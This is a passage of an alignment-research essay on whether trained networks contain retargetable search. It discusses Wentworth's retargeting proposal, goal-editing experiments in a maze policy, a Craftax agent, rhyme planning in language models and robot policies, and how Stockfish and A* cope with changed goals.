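For Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, the important difference is whether a search runs on the world itself or on a representation of it. He imagines looking through a pile for the heaviest rock that doesn't exceed a reference weight. Someone can compare the rocks on a balance, or weigh them all first and run the same procedure on a spreadsheet of the weights. The spreadsheet takes more work to make, but it can be reused for other questions about the pile.

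Wentworth also counts thermostats as optimizing directly in the world, like the person with the balance. Unlike that person, who can keep the best rock so far, the tank's controller keeps nothing from the levels it passes through. Wentworth notes that an optimal controller might minimize an expected cost without representing a model or optimizing over one.

The table also shows that the two solvers differ only in degree. $x_2$ reaches its final value in one step, because 0.25 happens to be the ideal step size for it. If the program used a step size of 0.5 for $x_1$, it would find the whole answer in one step, by essentially the same arithmetic as elimination. Vendrov likewise regards search as a continuum, on which "an infinitely efficient search is just optimal control".

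The ideal step sizes depend on the function's second derivatives, which measure how quickly its slopes change. Strang, in the lecture *Gradient Descent*, explains that people use only first derivatives when there are too many variables to compute the second ones. With a million variables, there are about 500 billion different second derivatives. Approaching the answer through candidates then often takes less computation.

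### Whether elimination is search

Vendrov and Wentworth argued about this in the comments on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. Wentworth said that gradient descent does almost none of its work by directly evaluating the consequences of actions. Vendrov still considered it a central example of search because it typically evaluates millions of candidates on realistic problems. He thought human problem-solving was much less search-like, since people perhaps evaluate a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. He found it "quite strange" to call Gauss-Jordan elimination search, since it computes the best solution without evaluating any possibilities.

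Vendrov guessed that Wentworth used "search" and "optimization" as synonyms, and said he would use Demski's word "selection" for his own narrower sense of "search". Wentworth confirmed that he uses "search" and a narrow sense of "optimization" almost as synonyms, since both take in an objective and return something that scores highly on it. He didn't dispute that elimination would qualify as search.

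Demski's distinction between selection and control doesn't classify elimination neatly. The method works from a description of the objective and must produce one good answer without trying any out, which Demski associates with control. But only its final output matters, as in selection.

Wentworth's usage suits his plan for retargeting networks. An engineer who wants to redirect a network needs to find where the goal goes in, and needs the rest of the machinery to work with the new goal. If the network contained an elimination routine, the engineer could redirect it by overwriting $b$, but would miss the routine by looking only for a process that compares candidates.

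Vendrov's narrower usage is better for predicting what training will produce and how it might fail. He doubts that training favours search, because evaluating candidates takes computing time. He suspects that, at a given level of capability, search is more brittle than control and more likely to generalize catastrophically, though this is only an intuition. He thinks either could be lethal in a sufficiently capable system.

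### How broad the class of goals has to be

Elimination easily passes Wentworth's test that a search method must not be specific to a small number of problems. One short program finds the bottom of every quadratic bowl, with any number of variables, and people use linear equations for tasks as different as designing circuits and fitting lines to data.

But the class is narrow in another way. If we add $x_1^6$ to $f$, the condition for $x_1$ becomes

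$$6x_1^5+2x_1=b_1.$$

No formula that uses only arithmetic and roots solves this equation for every $b_1$. Gradient descent needs only the new slope and, for some values of $b_1$, a smaller step. But it can get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest, and a grid of cells has no slope to follow. So both methods work only for certain kinds of goal, and the functional definition doesn't specify how many kinds are enough.

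It seems reasonable not to call a single closed-form solver general-purpose, however many problems it solves, because they are all of one kind. The same seems true of a thermostat, because it only holds one quantity at one value, whatever that quantity is. A commenter on *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* recalls Daniel Dennett's observation that a thermostat could equally well regulate the water in a tub or the speed of a car.

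A system could cover more kinds of goal by combining many solvers. In a comment on the post by johnswentworth, Oliver Sourbut does not count matrix inversion itself as search, but describes how a person might choose to use it. The person notices what kind of problem she has, remembers the method, judges that it will work, and applies it. She might instead have judged that there were too many variables and considered another method. In Sourbut's view, weighing methods this way is search, even if she accepts the first one she thinks of.

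A program could also choose its solver by a fixed rule, such as using elimination for every quadratic. It would cover many kinds of goal without weighing alternatives, although someone would have to add a solver for each new kind. The set of solvers would grow far more slowly than a table with an entry for every problem, so size alone doesn't rule out such a program.

Training could also more plausibly produce controllers than huge tables. Vendrov says that his argument against inner search doesn't apply to control, and that gradient descent might favour controllers, including hierarchical ones. Gradient descent might also favour internal representations of outcomes, like the thermostat's target temperature. An engineer who finds a target inside a trained network, changes it, and sees the network pursue the new target may therefore have found something like a thermostat's dial.

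## Trained networks redirected by small internal edits

Researchers have found targets of this kind inside a few trained networks. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that guides an agent through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Another group had trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights. It receives a picture of the maze and gives a probability to moving in each of four directions and to standing still.

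In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. In 5,239 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

About halfway through the network is a layer of 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels of 16 × 16. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose activity followed it. To test whether the network used this information, they ran it on one maze with the activations in those 11 channels copied from another. At the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, the most likely action changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in different places.

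The researchers then set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often walked to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation's position and ignored the real cheese. Specifying one position in a 16 × 16 grid takes only eight bits, so the edit cannot contain the route, which the network still has to compute.

### Scoring the edited network

To measure how well an edit works, Mini and colleagues look at the direct path from the start to the target square. If the path has $t$ steps, and the network gives probability $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ to the correct action at each of them, the score is

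$$P=\sqrt[t]{\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\cdots\pi(a_{t-1}\mid s_{t-1})}.$$

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities. For a path of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.243 and the score is its cube root, 0.62. Taking the root makes short and long paths comparable. Otherwise every distant square would score badly because the product would include more probabilities. A network that chose among the five actions at random would score 0.2 everywhere.

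With the real cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

These average scores don't give $R$, the share of targets that an edit makes the agent reach reliably. If the correct action has a probability of 0.647 at every step, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is only about 1.3 per cent. But an agent that makes a wrong move can turn back and still arrive, and an agent that always took its most likely action would arrive every time.

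The scores fall as mazes get larger and as the target square gets further from the path between the start, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner. Editing seven of the more effective channels raised the average score at every distance from that path, but scores for distant squares were lower both before and after the edit. This is probably because the network was trained only to reach cheese near the corner. It often fails to go to real cheese far from the corner, so an edit that imitates cheese would have the same limitation.

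Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the network's activations as it ran. In many mazes, the agent then behaved as though it could not see the cheese. The same difference also worked in a maze with different walls, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. So the 11 channels seem to hold the cheese's location, and editing them is much like moving the cheese in the picture.

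This is encouraging for John Wentworth's plan to retarget a network's search, because a person found a target inside a trained network and changed it without retraining. But the plan would work best if the target were in one place, and here it is in at least 11 channels and probably elsewhere. The pull towards the corner is also separate from this target. Adding activations associated with the corner strengthened that pull, but subtracting them did not weaken it.

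### One route to every square

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The agent never has to choose between routes to the same target, so the experiments can't show whether it would compare them.

The network does have to choose between the cheese and the corner, and there is some evidence that it uses more than the cheese's position to do so. Three distances, including the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. In one example, the agent became far less likely to go for the cheese when the path to it became longer but the straight-line distances stayed the same. The number of steps depends on the walls, so the network must compute something about the layout.

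But the straight-line distance to the cheese also seems to affect the choice, even though it doesn't change how long the walk takes. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. They are less sure that straight-line distance matters than that path length does, because the two are closely correlated.

A network could also solve these mazes without comparing routes. It could treat any open square with only one open neighbour as a wall, unless the agent or the cheese is on it, and repeat this until nothing changes. In a maze without loops, only the route to the cheese remains. Each pass depends only on neighbouring squares, which suits a convolutional network, although this network's 15 convolutional layers would be too few to fill in long dead ends one square at a time. Nobody has shown that the network uses this method, but a system that did could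 handle new walls and new targets without ranking plans.

Ivan Vendrov had suggested that training on randomized mazes might produce search. The maze network would be a good place to look for it, but the mazes would need loops, so that two routes led to the cheese. If the agent switched to the longer route as soon as someone blocked the shorter one, the case that it compares routes would be stronger.

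### Five hundred weights out of five million

Wentworth's proposal also inspired Thomas Bush, who describes a similar attempt in *Searching for Goals*. His agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, in which a player gathers resources, makes tools, fights monsters and tries to survive. The game rewards increasingly complex achievements. Bush chose it because he thought it might encourage an agent to reason far ahead and aim that reasoning at different goals. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

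Bush first looked for goals in the agent's activations. He trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict what the agent was trying to do. They were highly accurate, but probes that used only the raw observation were just as accurate. A player's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next, so the probes may have detected the situation rather than a goal. Bush also added the probes' learned directions to the agent's activations, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals.

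In his second method, he edited the weights. He made copies of the agent and trained each one for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows, while penalizing large changes to the weights. He then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward. Each result is an average over 1,000 episodes.

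This edit changes a small share of the weights but contains a lot of information. At 16 bits each, 500 weights take 1,000 bytes, nearly seven times as much as the grid table's 600 stored moves. That could be enough room for a useful set of new rules as well as the name of a new goal. Finding the weights also required retraining a copy of the agent. The agent that receives them needs no training, but neither does a tank controller when an engineer replaces its gain with one calculated for a new penalty.

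Bush concludes that the agent has "retargetable goal-conditioned reflexes" but no long-horizon reasoning that can be redirected to a new goal. On this view, the agent has many rules that link a situation directly to an action, such as approaching coal when coal is visible. Training it to gather coal strengthens the coal rules relative to the others. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent already did in the ordinary game, so training may only have had to strengthen existing skills. The transplanted weights also seemed specific to each goal, and Bush found no common set of goal weights that could be redirected to an arbitrary target.

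He still calls the weight experiments inconclusive, because the transplants would work under either of two explanations. The transplanted weights might belong to a circuit that evaluates actions against goals, in which case the edit changes how much each goal counts. They might equally strengthen an immediate association between situation and action. He thinks it unlikely that any such evaluation is based on long-term planning.

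The probe results are also inconclusive. They suggest that the agent doesn't represent the tested goals in a simple linear form, but it could represent them in another form, or represent goals that nobody tested. The raw observation also predicted the goals so well that the agent's activations could hardly improve on it. Testing a goal that requires an unfamiliar sequence of steps would help. If coal were visible across water, for example, a stronger tendency to approach coal would only take the agent to the shore. An agent that planned could build a bridge first, which would be evidence of planning if the agent had not already learned a rule for that situation.

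Bush contrasts his Craftax agent with a network that plans ahead in the box-pushing game Sokoban, where the environment makes retargeting infeasible. He also suggests that a language model might be easier to retarget than his agent, because its training text may have given it goals about almost anything.

### Changing the last word of a line

Language models can follow a new prompt, but editing their activations can show whether they form a target before they write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a target while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming poems. They had trained a second network to describe the model's activity using 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognizable word or idea.

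In the main example, the first line of a couplet describes someone seeing a carrot and ends with "grab it". The model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to find a rhyme.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also suppressed the features for both words, added a feature for "green", and repeated the edit at different positions in the text. This edit changed the final word only when applied at the line break.

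The edit also affects words earlier in the line. The "rabbit" features strengthened features that are active before comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". Without the "rabbit" features, the model no longer wrote a comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues added the features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after a line ending in "gentle light", adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

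That line makes sense, but it no longer rhymes. The edit gives the model a new final word, which is still retargeting if the goal is to reach a chosen word, but the model becomes worse at writing couplets. The edit is also a much smaller change than replacing an objective that governs everything the model does.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their tools may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan. They also warn that their examples are cases where the method worked, and that it gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

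### Whether choosing a rhyme is search

The case for calling this search is that it seems to meet the process definition. The model has two candidate endings before it starts the line. It selects one, apparently because that ending fits both the rhyme and the subject, and then chooses earlier words that lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues also describe the model as working backwards from its goal, which is a familiar way to search.

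But active features for both "rabbit" and "habit" are weak evidence that the model worked out a possible line for each word and chose the better one. The sound of "grab it" could activate every word with a similar ending, and the carrot could make "rabbit" the strongest of them. Language models score every possible next token even when they only recall a fact, so having several words available doesn't mean the model has compared plans.

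The later words don't require search either. A goal-conditioned policy could take "rabbit" as its goal and make "like a" more likely, just as it could take a grid cell as its goal and move right. Unusually, the model produces the goal itself. If the model dropped a closely associated word because no good line could lead to it, that would be stronger evidence of search.

Two added words are also too few to meet the functional definition, although they worked in poems on varied subjects.

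### Rhymes in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers have repeated the experiment on models with public weights. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme, such as "-ing", and over first lines with another, such as "-ight". They then subtracted the first average from the second and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at one token near the end of a new first line.

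In most of the models, the edit produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the original one. It also changed the words before the rhyme. One model's line originally began "Soaring above where true joy" and ended in "sing". After the edit, the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In another test, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the models complete the rest. All the models produced words with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had already made that rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as a billion weights.

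Whether such an edit is evidence of planning depends partly on where it takes effect. An internal edit at the last word of the first line is rather like replacing that word. A model with no plan could look back at it on reaching the end of the second line and follow the edited rhyme. An effect at the line break is better evidence that the model has already prepared a target.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared two positions, the line break and the last word of the first line, in three families of models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. The best version of this edit switched the rhyme in 63 per cent of samples in Gemma-3-27B (95 per cent interval, 48 to 78 per cent), but it had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.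 The same edit at the last word of the first line worked well in both Qwen and Llama, so these two models seem to keep using the word itself.

The main results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, but the difference between the models is large. All three models had information about the rhyme at the line break, but only one clearly used it there, so a successful probe is not enough to show that a model uses the information.

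*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* is more sceptical about planning in couplets. Its definition of planning also requires the planned word to shape the words before it. The larger Qwen-3 models completed more than half of the couplets with a rhyme and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom planned far ahead. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models and found signs of preparation in all of them. The two results may be compatible, because a model can favour a family of rhymes without a representation of one particular word controlling the line.

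A replication in smaller models turned out to be weaker than it first appeared. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) suppressed one group of rhymes in Gemma 2 2B and added the word "around" at each position in a prompt. The probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457 at the last position and hardly changed at the others. Although this resembled the result for Claude, the last position came immediately before the word that the model had to write, so the edit could change that word, but there were no words in between for the model to plan. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin reports that the same kind of edit has no effect at the line break in the models tested.

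Given these studies, at least some language models probably form a target several words ahead and write towards it. The studies provide much less evidence about search, because none of them shows a model comparing two ways of completing a line.

### Robot actions that changed without a new goal

An internal edit can also change what a system does without giving it the intended goal. *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that take a verbal instruction as input. One test kept the scene the same and asked for each available object in turn. Ten policies followed every instruction in 3.9 per cent of 1,000 scenes. Choosing an object at random each time would have achieved 16 per cent. An agent based on GPT-6 achieved 88 per cent on a smaller sample, so the instructions could be followed.

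The policies mostly had the skills they needed. But each training task with coloured blocks had one fixed goal, so the robot never had to use the instruction to choose between objects. A goal input doesn't make a policy retargetable if the policy can succeed in training without using it.

Li and colleagues also edited the activations of one policy, Motus, which predicts a short video of the future along with the robot's actions. They gave it a scene with three blocks and asked for either the red or the blue one. They replaced its internal representations of the near future with those from a run with the other instruction, and kept the camera images, the robot's state and the random noise the same.

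They measured how much the commands to the robot's joints changed, and whether the planned movements shifted towards the other block relative to the original one. The table gives averages over 80 conditions, with 95 per cent intervals for the shift:

| Edit | Change in joint commands (radians) | Relative shift towards the other block (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the whole instruction | 0.096 | 2.53 (0.73 to 5.34) |
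| Replace the future representations | 0.030 | 0.56 (−0.02 to 1.30) |
| Use a scrambled replacement of the same size | 0.003 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.16) |

Replacing the future representations changed the actions ten times as much as the scrambled replacement did, so their content mattered. But the shift towards the other block was only about half a millimetre, and its interval includes zero. A positive shift would not necessarily bring the gripper closer to that block, because it measures only the difference between two distances. Li and colleagues conclude that the edit affected the actions, but say they have not shown that it usefully transferred the goal. They call the analysis exploratory, and they never ran the robot with the edited actions.

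There may have been very little to transfer, because Motus followed both instructions in only 1 of 40 pairs of trials. Its predicted videos usually showed the robot approaching the same block whichever one the instruction named. The videos clearly showed different targets in only two of the comparisons, and there the edit shifted the movements 4.4 mm the wrong way. Both comparisons came from the same starting arrangement, so they provide little evidence about edits of this kind in general.

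Another policy in the study, $\pi_{0.5}$, followed both instructions in 29 of 40 pairs. Transplanting activations between two of its successful runs would be a fairer test, because the runs would have different targets. The robot would need to carry out the edited actions to see whether it picks up the other block or only moves differently.

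## Chess engines, whose heuristics serve only one goal

Anyone can read a chess engine's search in its code, so nobody has to infer it from activations. The open question is what happens to the search when the goal changes. Stockfish is a free engine that plays better than any human. Its developers say it can examine more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware.

### How Stockfish chooses a move

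Stockfish's documentation starts from an algorithm called minimax. The program tries each of its moves, then each reply, and so on to a fixed depth, counted in plies (moves by one side), and scores every final position. White picks the moves that lead to the highest score, and Black picks those that lead to the lowest. Stockfish repeats this at depth 1, then depth 2, and so on until its time runs out.

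Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as a full minimax search with less work. Suppose the program has found that move A is worth at least +0.5 to White, and that Black's first reply to move B leads to −1. The program can drop B without looking at Black's other replies, because they can't make B better for White. This works for any numerical score, as long as one side tries to maximize it and the other tries to minimize it.

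When a line reaches its full depth, the engine usually searches captures a little further. This avoids scoring a position in which a piece is about to be captured, according to a comment in the Chessprogramming wiki's *CPW-Engine root*, the code of a small teaching engine. Stockfish then scores the position with a neural network. Its developers removed the last handwritten scoring rules in version 16.1. For Stockfish 19, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by the network of another engine, Leela. A score of +1.00 corresponds to a 50 per cent chance of beating an equally strong opponent.

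Alpha-beta saves the most work when the program tries good moves first. Stockfish starts with the best move it has stored for the position, and orders many of the others by how well similar moves did elsewhere in the search. Its many pruning rules skip moves that look unpromising, and it searches other doubtful moves less deeply. Unlike alpha-beta, these rules are guesses, and they sometimes make Stockfish miss a short checkmate that plain minimax would find.

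They also save a lot of work. According to the documentation, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per ply at depth 50, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. That makes $1.5^{50}$, or about 640 million positions. A program that tried 30 moves at every ply would reach that number before it finished the sixth ply.

### Where the goal of winning enters

Only a few lines of Stockfish's 2025 search code say what counts as a good result. If the side to move has no legal move, it gets the worst possible score when it is in check and a draw otherwise. But the goal of winning has shaped most of the other parts too:

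| Part | What it does | Connection to winning |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Scores positions at the end of a line | Learned from another engine's judgement of who is winning |
| Endgame tables | Give the result of positions with few pieces | Store only win, draw or loss |
| Mate-distance pruning | Drops lines that can't beat the quickest checkmate found | Assumes that nothing is better than a quick checkmate |
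| Razoring and futility pruning | Skip positions or moves whose scores are far from what matters | Use margins in the network's units |
| Exchange test | Skips moves that lose too much material | Uses the value of each piece for winning |
| Null-move pruning | Lets the opponent move twice, and stops if the position is still good enough | Assumes that moving is better than passing |
| Late-move reductions | Search moves late in the list less deeply | Depend partly on estimated chances of winning and losing |

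The developers also test proposed changes by running large numbers of games, which tunes the many constants in these rules for winning. The endgame tables store the results of searches done in advance, and those results are useful only for the goal they were computed for.

### Counting pawns instead

Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, used Stockfish to object to John Wentworth's plan for retargeting a network's search in a comment on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (also in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*). Xu accepts that Stockfish's search is retargetable. But if someone wanted Stockfish to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has, he argues, its heuristics for recognizing a winning move would not help, and someone would probably have to recompute the whole endgame table.

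The new goal is too easy if taken literally. Each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain more, so the most it ever has is eight, whatever it plays. A harder version is to keep as many of its pawns as possible after 40 moves, or at the end of the game if that comes sooner.

With a small edit, a programmer can give Stockfish the goal of keeping as many of its own pawns as possible. The new evaluation counts the engine's pawns, and the same count replaces the win, draw or loss score when a game ends. The alpha-beta search runs unchanged, choosing moves as if the opponent were trying to minimize that count.

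The other parts then produce misleading results. White can lose a game on Black's second move with all eight pawns still on the board. This is a perfect result for the new goal, but it gets the worst possible score under the old checkmate scoring, which mate-distance pruning relies on. The usual way to win an endgame is to promote a pawn to a queen, which leaves one pawn fewer, so a table entry marked "won" may describe a position in which the engine should avoid the winning plan.

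The exchange test causes more trouble because it can hide good moves. Suppose the engine can save a pawn by giving up its queen for a knight. That may be an excellent trade for a program that only counts pawns, but the test still scores a queen far above a knight and may discard the move near the end of a line, before the search examines what follows.

Razoring depends on the units of the score. It cuts a line short if the position's score is more than $461+315d^2$ below the score required, where $d$ is the remaining depth, so the margin at depth 1 is 776. If the score were the difference in pawn counts, which is at most 8, the rule would never apply and the search would be slower. If the programmer made each pawn worth 1,000 points, the rule would apply whenever the engine was one pawn short at depth 1, but nobody would have checked whether that was a sensible place to stop.

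A careful programmer could switch off every rule that depends on winning. The result would be a correct but shallow search for pawns. Its evaluation would also be poor, because counting pawns at the end of a line doesn't distinguish eight safe pawns from eight pawns of which three will soon fall. The old network made this kind of forecast for wins. A new network could learn to make it for pawns, but it would need training on suitable games, which is more than a small edit. Xu likewise expects that finding the new heuristics would take "an entirely parallel learning process", and adds that equally good heuristics for the new goal might not exist.

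His example leaves out the parts of Stockfish that would adapt without help. The engine builds its move-ordering statistics during the search from moves that turned out well, so after the edit they would begin to favour moves that keep pawns. Another set of records, the correction history, adjusts evaluations according to patterns the search has just found. Both would need some time to fill up, but both depend on whatever score the engine is using.

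### Engines that play other kinds of chess

Some chess variants offer a test of this argument because they keep the pieces and moves of chess but change how a player can win. In king of the hill, a player can also win by moving the king to one of the four central squares, and in three-check, by giving check for the third time.

The official Stockfish plays only standard chess and two versions with shuffled starting positions. Those versions have the same goal and nearly all the same rules, so the engine can use the same search and evaluation. People use forks, which are separately developed copies of the code, for other games. One fork, Fairy-Stockfish, lets users define a new variant in a configuration file.

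Its developers had to rewrite more than the rules. They generalized the neural network so that it could handle other board sizes, new kinds of pieces, and "drops", in which a player puts a captured piece back on the board, and a Fairy-Stockfish page says that the networks for variants come from a similarly generalized copy of Stockfish's training code. An older Fairy-Stockfish page lists strong networks for particular games:

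| Game | Main change from chess | What the engine needed for strong play |
|---|---|---|
| Chess960 | Shuffled starting position | Nothing new; official Stockfish plays it |
| King of the hill, three-check | Another way to win | New rules and a network for the variant |
| Crazyhouse | Captured pieces change sides and can return | New rules, network inputs for drops, and a trained network |
| Xiangqi, shogi | Different board and pieces | New rules, a different network layout, and a trained network |
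| User-defined game | Whatever the file specifies | A configuration file, with a network as an optional extra |

The rows for king of the hill and three-check are the most informative, because the pieces in these variants move exactly as they do in chess. People still trained separate networks for them, which suggests that an evaluation for one way of winning is not good enough for another.

The engine plays surprisingly well without such a network. Fairy-Stockfish's *Playing strength* says that it usually reaches master level in user-defined variants it has never met, without any adaptation. With trained networks, it plays the major regional variants at a superhuman level. An older Fairy-Stockfish page compares it, using only its handwritten evaluation, with a version of Stockfish made for several popular variants, and puts the two within about 200 Elo points of each other. (A player rated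 200 points higher scores about 76 per cent on average.)

These are the project's own estimates, and it is hard to know what master level means in a newly invented game. The estimates also don't show how much a network adds in any one variant, since the games and the opponents differ. Results from ordinary chess give some idea of the size of the effect. Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11. The developers also retuned other parts of the engine for that release, so the network may not account for all of the improvement.

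A chess engine can be made more general and still play very well. At standard chess, Fairy-Stockfish is less than half as fast as official Stockfish and more than 100 Elo points weaker, which corresponds to scoring less than 36 per cent against it. That is a serious disadvantage in a competition between engines, but Fairy-Stockfish would still beat any human.

*Chess Variant Engines* lists other programs that accept custom rules, including Sjaak II and Fairy-Max, but these programs only play games that resemble chess. General game-playing programs accept a much wider class of games. They receive a formal description of an unfamiliar game, including how many points each player gets for each ending, and must start playing soon afterwards.

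Many of them use Monte Carlo tree search and estimate the value of a position by playing games from it to the end with random or nearly random moves. If someone changes the goal from winning to keeping pawns, the program counts pawns at the end of these games instead of wins. The whole search then follows the new goal without retraining or retuning. However, the estimates are crude because random play misses most of what skilled opponents would do, and such a program plays chess far worse than a specialized engine on the same hardware.

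### A* with the wrong estimate

In a small example on the grid, we can calculate exactly how much worse a search performs when its heuristic is for the wrong goal. A* search (pronounced "A star") is like breadth-first search, but it also estimates how many moves remain from each cell. It adds this estimate to the number of moves made so far and always explores the cell with the lowest total next.

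The 5 × 5 grid now has no walls. The program starts in the centre, at (3,3), and its goal used to be (5,5). The estimate for each cell is its distance from (5,5), counting rows and columns. Someone changes the goal test to (1,1) but forgets the estimate. The totals for every cell are on the left, and the totals with a correct estimate are on the right:

```
 Estimate for (5,5)       Estimate for (1,1)
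 12  10   8   8   8        4   4   4   6   8
 10   8   6   6   6        4   4   4   6   8
  8   6   4   4   4        4   4   4   6   8
  8   6   4   4   4        6   6   6   8  10
  8   6   4   4   4        8   8   8  10  12
```

With the old estimate, the new goal, (1,1), has the highest total on the grid, so the program examines all 24 other cells before reaching it. It starts with the nine cells in the bottom-right block and then works outwards. With the correct estimate, it examines at most nine cells, including the goal, or only the five on the route if it breaks ties in favour of cells further from the start.

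Both versions return a shortest route of four moves. The old estimate changes by exactly one between neighbouring cells, so it can delay finding a shortest route but can't make the program return a longer one. Stockfish has no such guarantee, because its pruning rules can remove a good move from the search.

The wrong estimate matters more if the program has limited time. Suppose it can explore only nine cells. With the old estimate, it always explores the nine in the bottom-right block, so it can reach only 9 of the 25 possible goals and its retargetability $R$ is 0.36. With an estimate that matches the goal, $R$ is 1. Removing the estimate doesn't help, because any program that explores in the same order regardless of its goal reaches exactly nine goals in nine steps. Without a time limit, $R$ is 1 in every case.

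### Whether heuristics depend on the goal

Rohin Shah made roughly this objection to Wentworth's plan. He argued that a model can't compare $10^{100}$ plans if it can only do $10^{15}$ calculations. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but most of the work would be deciding which plans to consider. An engineer who changed only the final comparison would get the best of the plans the model had generated for some other purpose. Shah said that retargeting A* would require changing both the goal and the heuristic, and that it was unclear how to find a new heuristic for something like human values.

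Wentworth replied that a program can generate heuristics by relaxing constraints. It drops some of the rules that make a problem hard, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer as an estimate. In a maze, it drops the rule against walking through walls. The remaining distance is then easy to calculate and can never be longer than the real route. On the walled grid used for the first breadth-first search, the estimate from the start to G is four moves, although the shortest route takes eight.

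The same formula works for every pair of cells. If the program calculates its estimates from the goal instead of storing them, one edit changes both the goal and the heuristic, and the mistake in the example can't happen. Wentworth also argued that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly on the goal. He included subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose, as money is for people.

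Null-move pruning is only partly independent of the goal. It suspends the rule that players take turns and uses the altered game to get an estimate with little computation. The procedure doesn't specify what the score measures, but it relies on moving being better than passing. This assumption fails in antichess, where players try to lose all their pieces and must capture whenever they can, so a player might do very well to pass.

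Relaxing constraints doesn't always give a useful estimate either. For the pawn goal, the obvious rule to drop is the one that lets the opponent move. If the opponent can't capture anything, the engine keeps every pawn it has, so the estimate is just the current number of pawns, which is the poor evaluation the edited engine already had. Dropping the opponent's moves removes most of the information because the opponent is what makes chess hard.

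More generally, Xu expected the best algorithm for a given objective and amount of computing to be specialized. He thought heuristics multiply a program's speed instead of adding a little to it. He compared trying random orders until a list is sorted with quicksort, a standard fast method. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons on average to sort them.

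The gain is as large as Xu says, but quicksort is a strange example of a method that can't be retargeted. A programmer can make it sort by price, age or name by changing the rule for comparing two items, and it stays just as fast. It exploits a fact about ordered lists that holds for every sorting goal. So a method can be highly specialized to its domain without being specialized to one goal, which is close to what Wentworth meant by heuristics that depend on the environment.

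Stockfish's network probably contains a lot of knowledge that would be useful for several goals. For example, strong pieces are useful for protecting pawns as well as for winning. They are even useful for losing when the opponent doesn't want to win. In a chess problem called a selfmate, White has to force Black to checkmate White, and usually needs powerful pieces to do it. If a programmer gave Stockfish this goal by reversing the sign of every score, the engine would throw its queen away. The network combines the strength of White's pieces and White's chance of winning in a single number, so reversing the sign reverses both. Knowledge like this is hard to reuse when a system stores only its value for one goal.

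Shah raised a similar worry about learned systems. If a model ran a single search for a single goal, he saw no reason training would not fill it with heuristics for that goal. Wentworth was imagining a search routine that the rest of the model calls with many different problems. The routine would generate its own heuristics or take them from a general library. Shah accepted this design as plausible after Wentworth added that a search has to be able to work on its own subproblems. He still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training and to rely less on search.

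The chess evidence fits Shah's and Xu's view of what the strongest play requires. A few lines of code can change what Stockfish searches for, but pursuing the new goal as well as it plays chess would take a new evaluation and probably new pruning rules. In terms of $R$, the engine is highly retargetable if the required competence $c$ is modest, and much less so if $c$ is the level at which it plays chess. Fairy-Stockfish supports Wentworth's view when $c$ is modest, since a general search with a general evaluation can apparently play quite well in games nobody prepared it for.

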